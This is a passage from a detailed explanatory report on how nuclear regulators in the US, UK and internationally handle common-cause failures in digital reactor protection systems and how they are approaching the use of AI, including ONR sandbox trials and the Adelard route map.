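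This reasoning covers the failure of one channel, but not a defect shared by all four. The 1971 criteria did not yet have a specific requirement for such a defect, but their introduction lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters applicants had to consider anyway. The Atomic Energy Commission had worried about these failures since at least early 1969, when it asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs for them.

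### The rule on failure to shut down

In 1984 the NRC dealt with one part of the problem, the case in which a common disturbance occurs and the control rods do not drop. Its rule, section 50.62 of the federal regulations on nuclear plants, requires the diverse feedwater and turbine equipment that Davis-Besse and other pressurised water reactors have. A boiling-water reactor must have three other things:

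- a second way to insert the control rods, diverse from the normal trip system
- a system that injects a boron solution to absorb neutrons
- equipment that automatically stops the recirculation pumps to reduce power.

Owners must install this equipment even if they can show that the normal trip system is very reliable. But the rule does not require a diverse way to start emergency injection after a pipe breaks, or to close the valves that seal the containment. In a digital plant, the computers that trip the reactor may also perform those functions.

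### The four points of 1993

In July 1993 the commissioners who head the NRC adopted a policy on digital common-cause failures, which they then called common-mode failures. It had four points:

1. The applicant assesses the defence in depth and diversity of the plant to show that it has dealt with these failures.
2. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant works out what would happen if the digital system also failed in this way.
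3. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing that function or another one that compensates. The applicant has to document why the same fault is unlikely to disable both.
4. The control room must have displays and manual controls, independent of the digital system, for the critical safety functions. In today's large reactors these are controlling the chain reaction, cooling the core, keeping enough water in the coolant system, sealing the containment and keeping it intact.

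The policy made the backup compulsory but also made it easier to provide. The commissioners treated digital common-cause failures as "beyond design basis", meaning less likely than the failures a plant must normally withstand. Applicants could therefore use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. For instance, they could start the calculation from the plant's usual power and temperature, and count on working equipment that the common failure would not affect. The backup also did not have to meet the standards for safety-related equipment, the NRC's strictest grade, if it was good enough to do its job reliably.

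### A protection-system upgrade, step by step

Suppose an owner wants to use four identical computers to replace the ageing analogue electronics that trip the reactor and start emergency cooling. The NRC's current guidance, Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 (May 2024), describes how NRC staff should review the owner's assessment.

How rigorously a system must be assessed depends on the system, and a reactor trip system needs the most rigorous assessment. The NRC contrasts it with a control room chiller, which may also be safety-related. If the chiller fails, the staff have time to cool the room by other means or shut the plant down. But if the chiller's controller were connected to the trip computers, the owner would have to assess both by the methods that suit the trip system.

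To work out what would fail together, the owner divides the design into blocks. A block is a piece of equipment or software whose internal failures would not credibly spread beyond it. The four computers could be separate blocks, but because they run the same program, the owner has to assume that a software defect affects all of them. A shared subroutine can also be a block. If the reactor trip and the emergency cooling use the same voting routine, a mistake in it could disable both.

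One way for the owner to rule out a common-cause failure is to build diversity into the digital system, for example by using one computer design in two channels and a different one in the other two. Each pair must be able to perform every safety function alone. The pairs may not share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure could disable a safety function, or a maintenance tool whose failure could affect both pairs.

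Testing can also rule out a common-cause failure, but only for very simple devices, because it has to cover every possible combination of inputs, every sequence of them and every path through the logic. A program that reads five sensors and converts each reading to one of 4,096 values has about 10¹⁸ possible input combinations. At a million tests a second, testing each combination once would take more than 36,000 years, and testing sequences would take even longer.

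The owner may propose another method if it has a sound technical basis. The NRC's example is a watchdog timer, a device that moves equipment to a safe state when a computer stops responding. The timer must not depend on the computer's software. It would detect a frozen program, but not one that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer.

**What happens if the system fails anyway?** The owner will probably have to assume that all four identical computers fail, and then go through the accident analysis one event at a time. The table shows how three events might turn out.

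| Event | What the failed computers do not do | Possible backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of feedwater | Trip the reactor and start auxiliary feedwater | The equipment already required by the 1984 rule |
| Small leak of coolant | Start emergency injection | The crew starts the pumps by hand, using separate gauges and switches |
| Large pipe break | Start emergency injection within minutes | A new automatic system |

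For a common disturbance such as a loss of feedwater, the calculated radiation dose must not exceed 10 per cent of the guideline value for accidents, and the coolant system must remain intact. For a serious accident, the dose limit is the full guideline value, and the containment must remain intact.

The owner can count the equipment required by the 1984 rule as a backup only if it responds to the event in question and is free of the fault that disabled the computers. It might share that fault if the owner had also modernised it with the same make of computer and the same software.

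When the main system and the backup can both operate the same valve, a priority module selects which command controls the valve. It must always give priority to commands needed for safety. Both systems share the module, so the owner has to check that it cannot disable them both.

The owner also has to analyse cases where the computers act when they should not. The instruments on a pump or valve usually reveal such actions at once. But some defects trigger an unwanted action only when a particular set of signals appears, so a trouble-free start-up does not rule out these defects.

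The owner may leave a weakness uncorrected if it can justify doing so. For the large pipe break, the owner might argue that large pipes leak before they break, and that the crew would detect the leak and act in time. That argument needs evidence about the pipes, the leak detectors and the crew's procedures at that site.

### What the Commission changed in 2023

Under the 1993 policy, a plant needed a diverse backup whenever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, even if losing that function would hardly change the risk of an accident. In August 2022 Dorman, then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to allow exceptions based on risk, arguing that digital design methods, the plants' risk models and the NRC's guidance on using those models had matured. The commissioners approved the request with changes in May 2023 (SRM-SECY-22-0076).

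| Subject | 1993 policy | Since May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method of analysis | Realistic analysis of each event | Realistic analysis, a risk-informed approach or both |
| Common-cause failure that could disable a safety function | Diverse means compulsory | Diverse means compulsory only if the failure is risk-significant and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate |
| Separate displays and controls in the control room | Compulsory | Compulsory unless another approach gives a commensurate level of safety |

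The commissioners made the change to the last row. According to Dorman, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had asked for a risk-based exception to the requirement for separate displays and controls. The staff thought this impractical, because a crew without them could not operate the critical safety functions by hand once a common failure had disabled the digital system. The marked-up text in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows that the commissioners nevertheless allowed alternatives. Where the staff had written that an assessment "may" demonstrate that a common-cause failure is prevented, mitigated or not risk-significant, the commissioners also changed "may" to "must".

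The commissioners made the policy apply to every licensing route, so the developer of a new type of reactor can use the same options as the owner of an existing plant.

### What a risk calculation can replace

The new policy depends on the meaning of "risk-significant". Under Revision 9, a common-cause failure is not risk-significant if it adds less than 1 in a million a year to the frequency of core damage and less than 1 in 10 million a year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. For such a failure, the NRC's reviewers accept normal design, checking and testing of the digital system without requiring the owner to add a diverse backup.

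The owner can calculate the increase without knowing how likely the software is to fail. The simplest method is to assume the software is certain to fail and compare the result with that for a plant where it never fails. The figures below are invented.

| Function of the digital system | Times needed per year | Chance that the remaining equipment and crew fail to prevent core damage | Added core damage per year if the system always fails |
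| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a reserve cooling pump | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Start injection after a small leak | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Trip the reactor | 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

The first system is below the core damage limit and needs no diverse backup if it also meets the limit on large releases. The other two are well above the core damage limit. The owner could assume a pessimistic probability of failure instead of certain failure, but at 1 in 1,000 the trip system would still add 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, ten times the limit.

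The load sequencer defect at Turkey Point added about 2 in a million a year by the owner's cautious estimate, and would have been risk-significant under the 2024 limit.

Owners can argue that a plant could withstand a common-cause failure in an important system, but they cannot use the new policy to argue that good programming makes such a failure too unlikely to matter. Dorman told the commissioners that the staff would not approve that argument because there is so little experience of such failures. Current risk models also leave out many details of digital hardware and software, so they cannot show how much one design technique lowers the risk compared with another.

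That argument depends on how independent the remaining equipment is. In the first row, the rest of the plant fails to prevent core damage once in 2,000 times. If the same defect also blanked the crew's displays and raised that figure to 1 in 20, the added frequency would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, fifty times the limit. Reviewers therefore have to check that the model includes every system the failure could affect, as well as its effect on the crew.

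Besides passing the numerical test, the owner must meet the existing regulations and show that defence in depth and safety margins remain adequate. The more risk a risk-significant failure adds, the stronger the evidence must be. If the owner cannot show that its other measures are adequate, the plant must have a diverse backup, as the 1993 policy would have required.

Branch Technical Position 7-19 is guidance for NRC staff, not law, so an applicant may propose a different way of meeting the regulations. The 1984 rule, however, is a regulation, so an owner must have the shutdown equipment it prescribes even if they find that a common-cause failure is not risk-significant.

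### The 2026 proposal

The NRC has since proposed making the regulations themselves more flexible. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of them. The resulting reactor licensing proposal runs to more than 550 pages, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC published it on 16 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August.

Several of the proposed changes would affect protection systems. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an applicant could depart from the General Design Criteria without requesting an exemption. The NRC's slides on the proposal list changes to the introduction to the criteria and to Criterion 28, which covers control rod accidents. The wording of the criteria on independence and on separating control from protection would therefore not change.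 But an applicant who wanted to connect control and protection more closely than Criterion 24 allows could justify this in the application itself.

A new section, 50.220, would let applicants replace a specific acceptance criterion in the existing regulations with one based on risk or performance. Unlike an exemption, this alternative would not require special circumstances, such as a rule that would not serve its purpose in a particular case. The slides describe the option as covering all the regulations in the two main parts of the code on reactor licensing, one of which contains the 1984 rule. The NRC's summary of major provisions does not list a change to that rule. Draft guidance published with the proposal still treats a failure to shut down as an event that regulations require applicants to consider, however rare.

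The NRC would also let owners seek alternatives to every requirement in its section on codes and standards, rather than only some of them. This would change little for protection systems, because owners can already seek alternatives to the standards for protection and safety systems. In a separate proposal, the NRC (2025) would add the 2018 edition of the main standard for safety systems to the regulations and allow its use for reactors of all types.

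The proposed change most likely to affect digital upgrades concerns section 50.59, which determines when an owner may alter a plant without asking the NRC first. One condition is that the alteration causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions. The proposal would let owners show this with risk figures. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent expert advisers, the increase in core damage frequency would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the plant's total below 10⁻⁴ a year.

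For digital equipment, the result could depend almost entirely on the probability assumed for a common-cause failure. Suppose such a failure would add 10⁻³ a year to the core damage frequency if it were certain to happen. An owner who assumes a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets an increase of 10⁻⁷, which passes, while an owner who assumes 1 in 1,000 gets 10⁻⁶, which fails. Both could defend their choice, since nobody can yet estimate that probability with confidence. The NRC has asked for comments on whether the change would work at plants with digital systems. A digital upgrade could still need approval under a separate condition in Section 50.59, which covers malfunctions with results that the plant's safety analysis has not considered. The summary does not mention any change to that condition.

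The advisory committee supports the proposal in general, and notes that applicants would still have to show adequate defence in depth and safety margins. Some of its detailed comments concern the protective layers:

- The draft guidance assumes that a plant that complies with the existing regulations has adequate defence in depth. The committee accepts this for large water-cooled reactors, for which the NRC wrote those regulations. It is less sure about new designs with unfamiliar coolants and with protection and safety systems that are integrated, and suggests that they may need a separate assessment.
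- A new set of quality rules for repeat plants would require assurance for software in digital control systems only for functions under design-basis conditions. The committee points out that this leaves out equipment that is not safety-related but that the plant relies on for defence in depth. Many diverse backups are of this kind.
- To decide how strictly to treat a site, applicants would calculate the dose from an accident that nothing limits. The guidance does not make clear whether this includes a surge in the chain reaction without a shutdown, which in some very small reactors could do much more harm than a loss of cooling.

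The committee also warned that such a broad and rapid revision could contain contradictions, and that removing prescriptive rules could accidentally create new weaknesses.

The July proposal was not yet final in late October 2026. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on using test data from government reactor projects, as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations finalised under the president's order. The existing criteria remain in force until a final rule replaces them.

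A second proposal, from September, is easy to confuse with the July one. The main changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) cover subjects such as earthquakes, reporting and the licensing of control-room staff, but not protection systems. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the proposal for May, four months before it appeared, and the final rule for 23 November.

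### International design requirements

The IAEA sets standards that many countries build into their own rules. Its design requirements for nuclear power plants, last revised in 2016, call for a protection system that can override unsafe actions by the control system. If the two systems share a signal, the equipment that supplies it must meet the standards for protection systems. Under this rule, a learned model that corrected a temperature reading for both systems would count as part of the protection system, even if its developers intended it for control.

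The IAEA requires that computers in safety systems be developed through a documented, reviewable process and assessed by experts independent of the designers and the supplier. Designers must also consider common-cause failures that come from software. If a safety function is essential and nobody can demonstrate with high confidence that the computer is reliable enough, the plant must have a diverse means of performing that function.

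The IAEA bases its requirement for a backup on how well the owner can demonstrate the computer's reliability, while the NRC has since 2023 considered how much risk the computer's failure would add. The computer that starts a reserve cooling pump in the earlier example could pass the NRC's test with very little evidence about its software, because the rest of the plant makes up for its failure. Under the IAEA's requirement, the owner would first have to establish whether the pump is essential and, if so, how reliable its computer needs to be.

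### British limits on reliability

British law sets the ALARP goal and leaves operators to show in a safety case how their plant meets it, rather than listing the systems that a reactor must have. ONR's inspectors judge the case against the regulator's safety assessment principles, which are guidance and not law.

Those principles limit the reliability claims that inspectors will normally accept. Under the 2014 edition, an operator should not generally assume that common-cause failures will disable a system less than once in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods could support for a simple system, and a complex one may warrant only 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. For computer-based protection, the usual limit is 1 in 10,000.

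Four independent channels with a pfd of 10⁻³ each would miss a trip about four times in a billion demands. The limit for common-cause failures allows the operator to claim no better than 10⁻⁵, which is 2,500 times worse. If the plant needs 10⁻⁷ and its protection runs on computers limited to 10⁻⁴, the remaining factor of 1,000 has to come from something else, usually a second system. The operator then has to justify multiplying the two figures. The limits can therefore lead to a diverse backup even where no rule requires one, as at Sizewell B.

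ONR expects an operator to support the figure of 1 in 10,000 with two kinds of evidence about the software. The first is "production excellence", which means that the developers followed suitable standards from the specification to the final tests. The second is an independent check of the finished product through code analysis and statistical testing. The 50,000 tests that ONR expected for the UK EPR were part of this check. If the development process had weaknesses, the operator has to compensate for them with further measures.

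### The European Pressurised Reactor

In 2009, regulators in Britain, France and Finland were assessing the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), designed by the French company AREVA. Its main protection system ran on one family of computers. A second family ran the normal controls and some of the functions meant to back up the protection system.

On 2 November 2009 the three regulators said in a joint statement that the original design did not comply with the principle of independence, because the links between the control and safety systems were too many and too complex. They explained that if a safety system protects the plant against a failure of the control system, the two should not fail together. AREVA and the owners agreed to change the design.

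The British version gained a non-computerised backup that can shut down the reactor and start essential cooling if both computer platforms fail. The designers also made communication one-way, so that the protection system could send data to less important systems but faults in those systems could not spread to it. They also lowered the reliability figures that the safety case assumed for the computers, which made the backup necessary. For example, a target of 10⁻⁹ could be divided into 10⁻⁴ for the main system, 10⁻² for the second and 10⁻³ for the backup, provided that all three failed independently.

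In their joint statement, the regulators agreed that protection must be independent of control, but not on how different a backup has to be, and the reactors ended up with different designs. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland also has a hard-wired backup. Flamanville 3 in France kept its two computer platforms without a separate hard-wired system like the British one, and the French regulator accepted this in 2012 after the owner, EDF, made further changes and provided more evidence.

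### One request under different regimes

Suppose an owner asks to leave out an automatic backup for the digital system that starts a reserve cooling pump. In the United States, the calculated increase in core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year would support the request, provided the release frequency was also low enough and defence in depth remained adequate. If the request concerned the diverse shutdown equipment in the 1984 rule, the same calculation would not be enough under current regulations, and the owner would need an exemption.

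A British operator could present the same figure, but ONR would also ask what a backup would cost, because under ALARP an operator may refuse an improvement only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Over forty years, a perfect backup would prevent an expected 0.00002 core-damage accidents. That might not justify a new computer system with its own sensors and cables, but it could justify a simple pressure switch that starts the pump. British inspectors could therefore insist on a backup that the NRC would let an owner omit.

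A US owner must install the equipment that the 1984 rule lists, even if the plant's trip system is unusually reliable. A British operator could try to persuade ONR that a different arrangement reduces the risk just as well. The US owner knows in advance what to buy, but the British operator, who has more freedom, may not learn until late in the assessment that the design needs another system, as happened with the EPR.

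## What have regulators said and done about AI?

Regulators wrote their rules for digital protection systems with conventional software in mind. Their work on AI so far consists mainly of shared principles, commissioned research and trials with industry, none of which binds plant owners. Regulators expect layered defences to apply to AI too, and their papers report no approval of a machine-learning model for a protection function. US plants have adopted AI quickly, but they use it to find documents and prepare paperwork.

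### AI in plants by late 2026

In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which helps staff search very large document collections, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). An IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI tools during the year, and that most accepted. Another supplier, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 US partners.

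NIVA is a joint industry project. In slides for an NRC symposium in March, Austin (2026) listed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body, as the sponsor and the research institute EPRI as the manager. The slides included a warning that all the screenshots showed unverified output. Atomic Canyon trained NIVA's underlying models on 53 million pages of nuclear documents, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

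The Nuclear Energy Institute (2025) described three initial uses of AI: passing on knowledge to staff, searching records of past events, and helping to plan the troubleshooting of degraded components. Troubleshooting has the closest connection to safety. If an AI assistant recommended the wrong lubricant for a plant's two emergency feedwater pumps and technicians followed the advice, both pumps would have the same fault, much as poor maintenance wore both trip breakers at Salem. Other plants that ask the same assistant might receive the same advice.

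Some plants use AI tools connected to their own records. Diablo Canyon in California began installing Atomic Canyon's Neutron software in November 2024. Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) describes this as the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. Neutron can draw on a station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The operator Southern Nuclear has built its own AI agents to help staff prepare maintenance work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*.

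All these tools inform or advise people. According to an article quoted on Slashdot, the Nuclearn and NIVA models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Lee, Lim and Beja-Battais and their colleagues ran their learned reactor controllers on simulators. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that in April 2026 there were still only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations anywhere, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

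### Four categories of AI use

In their 2024 paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC sort uses of AI into four categories by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without people. The regulators supplied the table's examples for categories three and four, while those for one and two are illustrative.

| Category | Effect of a failure on safety or security | Who decides | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
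| One | Minimal or none | People, with help from AI | An assistant finds old training records |
| Two | Minimal or none | AI, with little or no human involvement | AI adjusts the heating in an office building |
| Three | Could be significant | People, with help from AI | AI helps to design or maintain a safety system |
| Four | Could be significant | AI, with little or no human involvement | AI optimises a control or protection algorithm |

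Developers may have more freedom in category one, and regulators may examine the other categories more closely. In category three, regulators want a robust process for checking the AI's answers, because an unnoticed error could still significantly affect safety. In category four, there may be too little time for such a check.

A tool's category depends on how people use it. An assistant used to find a training record belongs in category one. If an engineer asks the same assistant how to repair an emergency pump, that use belongs in category three. If the plant later lets the assistant send repair instructions directly to a maintenance robot, it moves to category four. An owner who classified the assistant only when buying it would miss both changes.

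The scheme also depends on the owner understanding how a failure could spread. The turbine-maintenance model that the regulators describe would look harmless to an owner who did not trace its effect on reactor trips. The regulators describe their chart as one way to think about risk and do not claim that it measures risk.

### Layers without a reliability figure

The three regulators list diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation as proven ways to manage risk, and write that these approaches "are likely to remain applicable for AI systems". They say that in some uses a failure may have such serious consequences that an operator would find AI very hard to justify, but that better design and analysis methods may eventually show that AI can be relied on even there.

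Regulators have found that nobody can quantify an AI component's failure probability, which for now makes it hard to credit the component as a protective layer. Suppose a plant needs a combined probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷ and has a conventional protection system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴. A second, independent system would need a pfd of 10⁻³. If that system depends on a learned model and nobody can support any figure for it, a cautious analyst has to assume that it always fails. The combined pfd then stays at 10⁻⁴, and the plant needs another conventional system to supply the missing factor of 1,000.

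The lack of a figure matters less if an owner can show that the plant is safe even in the worst case. Under the NRC's risk test for digital systems, an owner can assume that the software always fails, so the test does not depend on how the software works. In principle, an owner could apply it to a learned model that starts a reserve pump. But the owner would also have to consider what happens if the model starts the pump at the wrong time, and meet the other requirements for safety software.

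The regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. If they decide they need guidance or rules on AI, each agency will develop them through its usual process. They intend to harmonise their approaches as far as practicable, but approval of a system in one country would not oblige the others to accept it. An owner can therefore use the paper to predict what an inspector will ask, but cannot cite compliance with it as proof that a system is acceptable.

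### Adelard's route to deployment

In April 2026 ONR published two research reports it had commissioned from the consultancy Adelard. One describes the difficulties of showing that AI is safe, and the other is the route map for regulating and introducing it. According to ONR's summary, Adelard concluded that research has not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences, but that plants can use AI in a wide range of applications alongside other technology. ONR itself now sees signs that suitable system designs may allow operators to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

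Adelard proposes that plants begin with simple, less critical uses and apply what they learn to harder ones.

| Type of use | Condition for using AI | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal safety risk | The AI does not interfere with safety functions | Predicting maintenance, drawing attention to alarms, answering staff questions |
| Safety-related and easy to limit | Conventional equipment can restrict the AI and detect most of its failures | Limited control of plant equipment, or a trip function with a conventional system or operator as backup |
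| Safety-related and hard to limit | The consequences of failure are low enough to tolerate, for example because the plant has a safe state | A neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto |
| Safety-critical | The benefits justify the risk, and strict restrictions apply | A model whose reasoning people can follow, under effective human supervision |

A trip function appears in the second row because something else backs it up. If an owner relied on the same model alone to shut down the reactor, it would belong in the last row. A system's place on the route therefore depends as much on its backup as on the AI's job.

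Adelard also recommends starting with AI that informs, advises or has limited control before trying fully autonomous systems. It considers information and advice less risky than control, but warns that misleading advice to operators on a critical decision could still be dangerous. NIVA and similar assistants fit the first row of the table when they only find documents. Adelard also puts AI that writes software or design documents in that row, but only if people check the results, because an unchecked mistake could end up in the plant.

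The route map divides the research and regulatory work into three overlapping phases:

- **Phase 1, one to two years:** researchers identify the gaps, and ONR develops a framework for regulating AI.
- **Phase 2, one to five years:** regulators accept the first AI systems for uses that demand little reliability.
- **Phase 3, three to ten years:** operators become able to justify more critical systems, such as AI in control rooms.

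Adelard first drew up the route map in research it reported in 2021. Five years later, it judged that the nuclear industry was still in the early stages of Phase 1. If the phases are counted from 2026, operators might be able to justify critical systems between 2029 and 2036. Adelard says the pace will depend on how much the industry wants AI and how fast the research progresses. It lists possible obstacles, including a shortage of experts, poor standards, accidents with autonomous systems elsewhere, and the cost of assuring AI compared with conventional equipment.

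#### Why the usual evidence falls short

ONR expects two kinds of evidence for safety software: good development practice and an independent check. Adelard doubts that these will give enough confidence in most AI components.

Good practice works for conventional software because reviewers can find mistakes by checking each stage of development against the one before, comparing the code with the design and the design with the requirements. The developers of a learned model usually cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of the trained network, so a careful process may still leave faults that nobody can locate. The process is also hard to judge, because methods change so quickly that an accepted standard could soon be out of date.

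The independent check then has to rely heavily on testing. Adelard thinks that in most applications a person would have to decide whether each answer was right. If a reviewer spent one minute on each of the 50,000 tests that ONR expected for the UK EPR, it would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. A simulator could judge trip decisions much faster, but it would not be an independent check on a model trained with it.

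Adelard therefore suggests that ONR consider replacing these two kinds of evidence with more detailed claims about particular properties of an AI system, each supported by its own evidence. General principles such as transparency would not be enough. For example, some AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Adelard asks whether that text explains the decision or is only a record to inspect. An operator who used the text as evidence would have to show that the model's decision followed from it.

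### ONR's trials with industry

ONR has also tested its approach on real proposals. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates environmental protection in England, piloted a regulatory sandbox with two AI applications. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through a new technology together before anyone applies for permission to use it. They found that an AI system can perform much worse on new data with a different level of noise, and that operators should watch for changes in the system's behaviour as equipment such as motors ages.

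A larger, government-funded sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026. Its stated aims were to speed up the safe use of AI and to move gradually from uses with little autonomy and safety significance towards more demanding ones. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations of a review of nuclear regulation, including one for a programme to increase the use of digital technology and AI.

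The participants wrote mock safety arguments for each application. These had to support three claims: the requirements are defined well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. All the applications used models that learn from labelled examples, perform one task and stop learning before they enter service.

#### Weld inspection

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant proposed using AI to inspect radiographs, the X-ray-like images that reveal flaws inside welds. Human radiographers do this work today, and a missed flaw could lead to a leak of radioactive material. Under the proposal, one AI component would look for defects, and another would decide which of them need action. A radiographer would then review all the images with actionable defects but only occasionally check those the AI had cleared.

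The target was to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects at 95 per cent confidence, which is the current industry standard. By the testing formula, the companies could support this figure if the AI found 29 defects in a row, or 45 out of 46. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ would need 30,000 successes.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show actionable defects and the AI detects 90 per cent of them, missing two. A radiographer who checks one in ten of the cleared images and never makes a mistake will find 0.2 of those two defects on average, leaving 1.8. Occasional checks may reveal over time that the AI is getting worse, but they are a weak second layer for any particular weld.

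The AI could still be as good as the present method, since the target matches the current standard. But the companies trained and tested their models only on images of defective welds, so the tests could not measure how often the AI would send a good weld for unnecessary repair. Images of real defects are also scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so developers may need artificial images or data from other industries.

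#### Waste handling

Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manage old British nuclear sites, proposed AI for handling radioactive waste. One system would film drops of radioactive sludge, estimate from their shape how runny the sludge is, and advise staff how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target was to judge at least two of every three drops correctly.

If each answer had a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, about 97 per cent of sets of three would meet this target. But the same model would judge all three drops, so it could get them all wrong if they came from a type of sludge missing from its training data. The developers had not yet created the training data when ONR reported on the project. Staff would make the final decision, so the container would not be filled on the AI's advice alone.

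Another system would identify particular items in mixed waste, a job people now do by eye, to help separate intermediate-level waste from less radioactive waste. A radiation detector that does not use AI would then check the items the AI identified. The manual process sends no items to the wrong waste category, and the companies want to keep that record. Their model currently detects about 80 per cent of the items.

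If the AI picks out a harmless object by mistake, the detector can show that it is not radioactive. But if the AI overlooks a radioactive object and the detector checks only the items the AI has picked out, nothing corrects the mistake. The model would overlook about 20 out of 100 radioactive objects. The detector would be a much stronger layer if it also checked the remaining waste.

The companies and public bodies involved expect large savings. Estimates for the sludge system range from £100 million to £500 million, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority puts the savings from automatic sorting at more than £400 million. The estimate for weld inspection is about £20 million for a typical new plant.

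#### What ONR concluded

ONR found no fundamental reason why these applications would be incompatible with existing British regulation. It also concluded that laws that set goals can accommodate AI more easily than detailed rules, which take time to catch up with technology. An operator in Britain can propose an AI system without waiting for a new rule. However, the sandbox shows only that a proposal can be discussed under the existing framework, since none of the applications has yet had to pass a formal assessment. In some of them, the AI also played a small enough role that other steps could limit the consequences of its mistakes.

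ONR also found that an operator that buys AI remains legally responsible for safety, so it needs staff who understand how the system can fail. It also found that suppliers may be unwilling to reveal their training data or methods, which could leave the operator without the evidence it needs for its safety case. ONR advises operators to deal with this early in their discussions with suppliers.

ONR says that not every change to an AI system requires complete revalidation, and it wants operators to have a way of deciding how much to repeat. Adelard warns that any change to the data, algorithm or training process probably means revalidating the trained model fully, because even the order of the training examples can alter the result. The two positions are compatible if an operator fully revalidates a newly trained model but repeats less of the work for a new display screen. Changes in the plant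 are harder to classify, because a new camera, for example, may leave the model untouched but give it images unlike those it was trained on.

ONR does not treat the sandbox report as a formal regulatory position. The findings are based on limited information about two groups of applications that use AI to analyse images, and the industrial partners had little time to comment on the report. If a company applies to use one of these systems, a separate regulatory team will assess it. The project did not examine AI that controls or shuts down a reactor, where the plant may have only seconds to respond.

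### The NRC and international bodies

The NRC's AI Strategic Plan covers the financial years 2023 to 2027. According to the three regulators' paper, it aims to build a workforce that understands AI, keep up with the technology and ensure that AI is used safely and securely in the activities the NRC regulates. The plan sets goals for the agency and does not specify what evidence an owner should submit. A separate NRC draft from November 2026 would remove wording that owners had read as preventing them from upgrading protection systems under existing digital guidance, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The draft concerns digital equipment in general.

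In 2025 the IAEA published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. ONR describes it as a broad introduction to current uses, the management of AI from design to retirement, data, and how people work with AI. In April 2026 the IAEA was preparing a further technical document on safety and security, with ONR's help. That document is likely to be more relevant to defence in depth, because it will cover the consequences of using AI as well as its deployment.

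Other international groups have also tried sandboxes. EPRI coordinated a pilot, and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, organised its first sandbox on AI. These projects could lead regulators to ask for similar evidence, which would help a company that wants to sell one AI system in several countries.

### Standards for nuclear software and for AI

Two sets of technical standards are relevant, and neither fully covers a learned model in a protection system. Nuclear standards such as IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 explain how to develop software for safety functions, but their writers did not have AI in mind. Newer AI standards cover the technology but were not written for reactors:

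| Standard | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 5469 (2024) | AI and functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment working correctly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | The stages in the life of an AI system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI and safety in road vehicles |

A reactor owner cannot simply adopt rules from another industry, such as the road-vehicle standard. A car can often reach a safe state by stopping, but a reactor owner also has to show that cooling will continue after the AI fails.

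In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) judged that standards for nuclear AI did not give enough assurance where a failure could have serious consequences, and that agreed standards were unlikely to appear soon. They recommended starting with existing nuclear standards and looking for gaps. For example, the owner of an AI system that advises control-room operators could apply the standards for control rooms, software and the classification of safety equipment. The owner would then list what those standards leave out, such as how operators can recognise a plausible but wrong answer, and add a safeguard for each gap. A safeguard could also use AI, but existing standards fully apply only to conventional safeguards.

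Adelard reached a similar view in 2026, finding that standards had advanced but were not yet mature enough to provide a solid basis for judging an AI system. In its route map, Adelard discourages premature standards, which could give poor methods official approval.

### What an operator must follow

| Document or law | Status | What it means for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US reactor regulations, including the 1984 shutdown rule | Binding | They apply whatever technology the owner uses |
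| British duty to reduce risk to ALARP | Binding | The operator has to justify AI against other options |
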